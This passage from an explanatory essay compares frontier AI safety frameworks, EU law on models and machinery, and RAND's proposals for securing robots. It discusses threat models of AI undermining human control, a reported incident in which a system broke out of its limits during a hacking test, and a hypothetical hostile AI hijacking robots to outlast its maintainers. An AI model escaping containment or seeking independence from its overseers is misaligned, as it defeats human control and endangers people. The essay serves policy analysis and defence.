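| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with extensive access, automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, AI that could undermine human control |

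None of the three frameworks has a category for controlling robots, though Google DeepMind, which also builds models for robots, tests the physical safety of those models separately. The omission makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe soon, because hacking and biology offer quicker routes than today's humanoids. But it makes the frameworks less useful for detecting AI that no longer needs people. A developer could follow its framework perfectly, and nothing in it would trigger a review when the developer's models became able to repair a power station through a robot.

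The developers disagree about whether to track persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI dropped it from its tracked categories in the 2025 revision and said it would deal with the risk through other policies, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own a few months later. The later trials against expert persuaders make Google DeepMind's choice look better.

Touzet and colleagues argue more broadly that measurements of capability are not measurements of risk. A model's score on a hacking test is one input, but the risk also depends on who would use the ability, which targets they could reach, and how much damage would follow. They recommend that developers model complete paths from hazard to harm, that independent experts audit the models, and that regulators compare the results with a level of risk that society has decided to accept. Modeling complete paths matters because, as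 the calculation above shows, the same capability adds very different amounts of risk depending on what else a plan needs.

A framework can also create some danger. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of hacking ability, which is one of the capabilities OpenAI tracks. An accurate test of a dangerous ability has to let the system use it, so testing needs better containment than ordinary use does.

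### European rules for models and machines

European Union law regulates general-purpose models separately from machinery. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not the model controls a robot.

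Factory and household robots come mainly under machinery law. A new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical controls against foreseeable tampering. An outside body must also assess any safety component that uses machine learning to change its own behaviour. Driverless cars and drones each have their own rules.

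The AI Act also sets duties for high-risk AI, including some AI built into regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Regulating models and machines separately makes sense for most products, since a regulator who understands brakes may know nothing about language models. But it can miss risks that come from combining them. A company could connect a general-purpose model to a robot whose safety components had passed their assessment. The developer would have tested the model and the manufacturer the robot, but possibly nobody would have tested what the model could do with that robot. The owner could also change the model later without changing the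 hardware.

Incident reports might reveal such problems, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty to report has important limitations. It uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue that regulators should interpret the duty according to its purpose, so that similar incidents are reported. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. An intrusion that exposes some private data and takes a company a few weeks to repair may not obviously qualify, even if it shows that a system has escaped its limits.

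### RAND's rules for robots

RAND's proposals would directly address the combination of AI software and robots. Vermeer and colleagues worry that somebody could hijack large numbers of robots, and they recommend three layers of protection: safe design, security requirements, and laws that include some outright bans.

Safe design mostly means building specialised robots. A manufacturer would include only the hardware and software that a job requires, and would have to justify anything more. A robot that cleans floors doesn't need hands, and one that helps elderly people out of bed doesn't need to move fast or grip hard. A robot without enough computing power to run a large AI model would also be less useful to a hostile AI. Unlike rules written into the software, these hardware limits still hold if an intruder replaces all the software.

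The required level of security would depend on the robot and the place. A robot vacuum cleaner could enter most homes and offices with few rules, would need more rules on a military base, and couldn't enter a military command centre. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest that robots might accept software updates only while stationary and plugged into an authorised charging station, and wireless signals only from authorised controllers. An encrypted link would let an authorised person steer a malfunctioning robot away from danger. A robot that had to shut down would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to wait for repair.

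If every robot in a city had to obey the same emergency stop signal, someone who stole the key could stop them all at once. Separate keys for each manufacturer or district would limit the damage but make the system harder to use in a real emergency.

Vermeer and colleagues would ban civilian robots that combine weapons, general physical skills and AGI. Governments could also ban fully automatic operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justified the extreme risk. Another option is to keep AGI out of robot controllers and use narrower AI for navigation and routine tasks. That would be hard to enforce, because a manufacturer could put narrow AI in the robot and have a more general system send it instructions from a data centre.

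The economic cost comes from losing the versatility that makes advanced robots worth buying. A hotel that could have used one humanoid to carry luggage, change beds and wash dishes would need three machines, each idle for part of the day. Vermeer and colleagues don't estimate this cost, but they find that nearly all, if not all, restrictions on combinations of abilities would carry an economic penalty. An American ban might also help the Chinese manufacturers whose influence RAND wants to reduce.

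There is a case for starting work on robot safety rules now, while designs and standards are still easy to change. For an AI that can already hire people and break into computers, robots are only one of several ways to act in the physical world, so the immediate benefit of strict rules might be small. But if an AI aimed to outlast the people who maintain its power supply, it would need capable robots under nearly every plan. The rules would then be worth much more, but by that time the robots might already be in millions of homes and factories.
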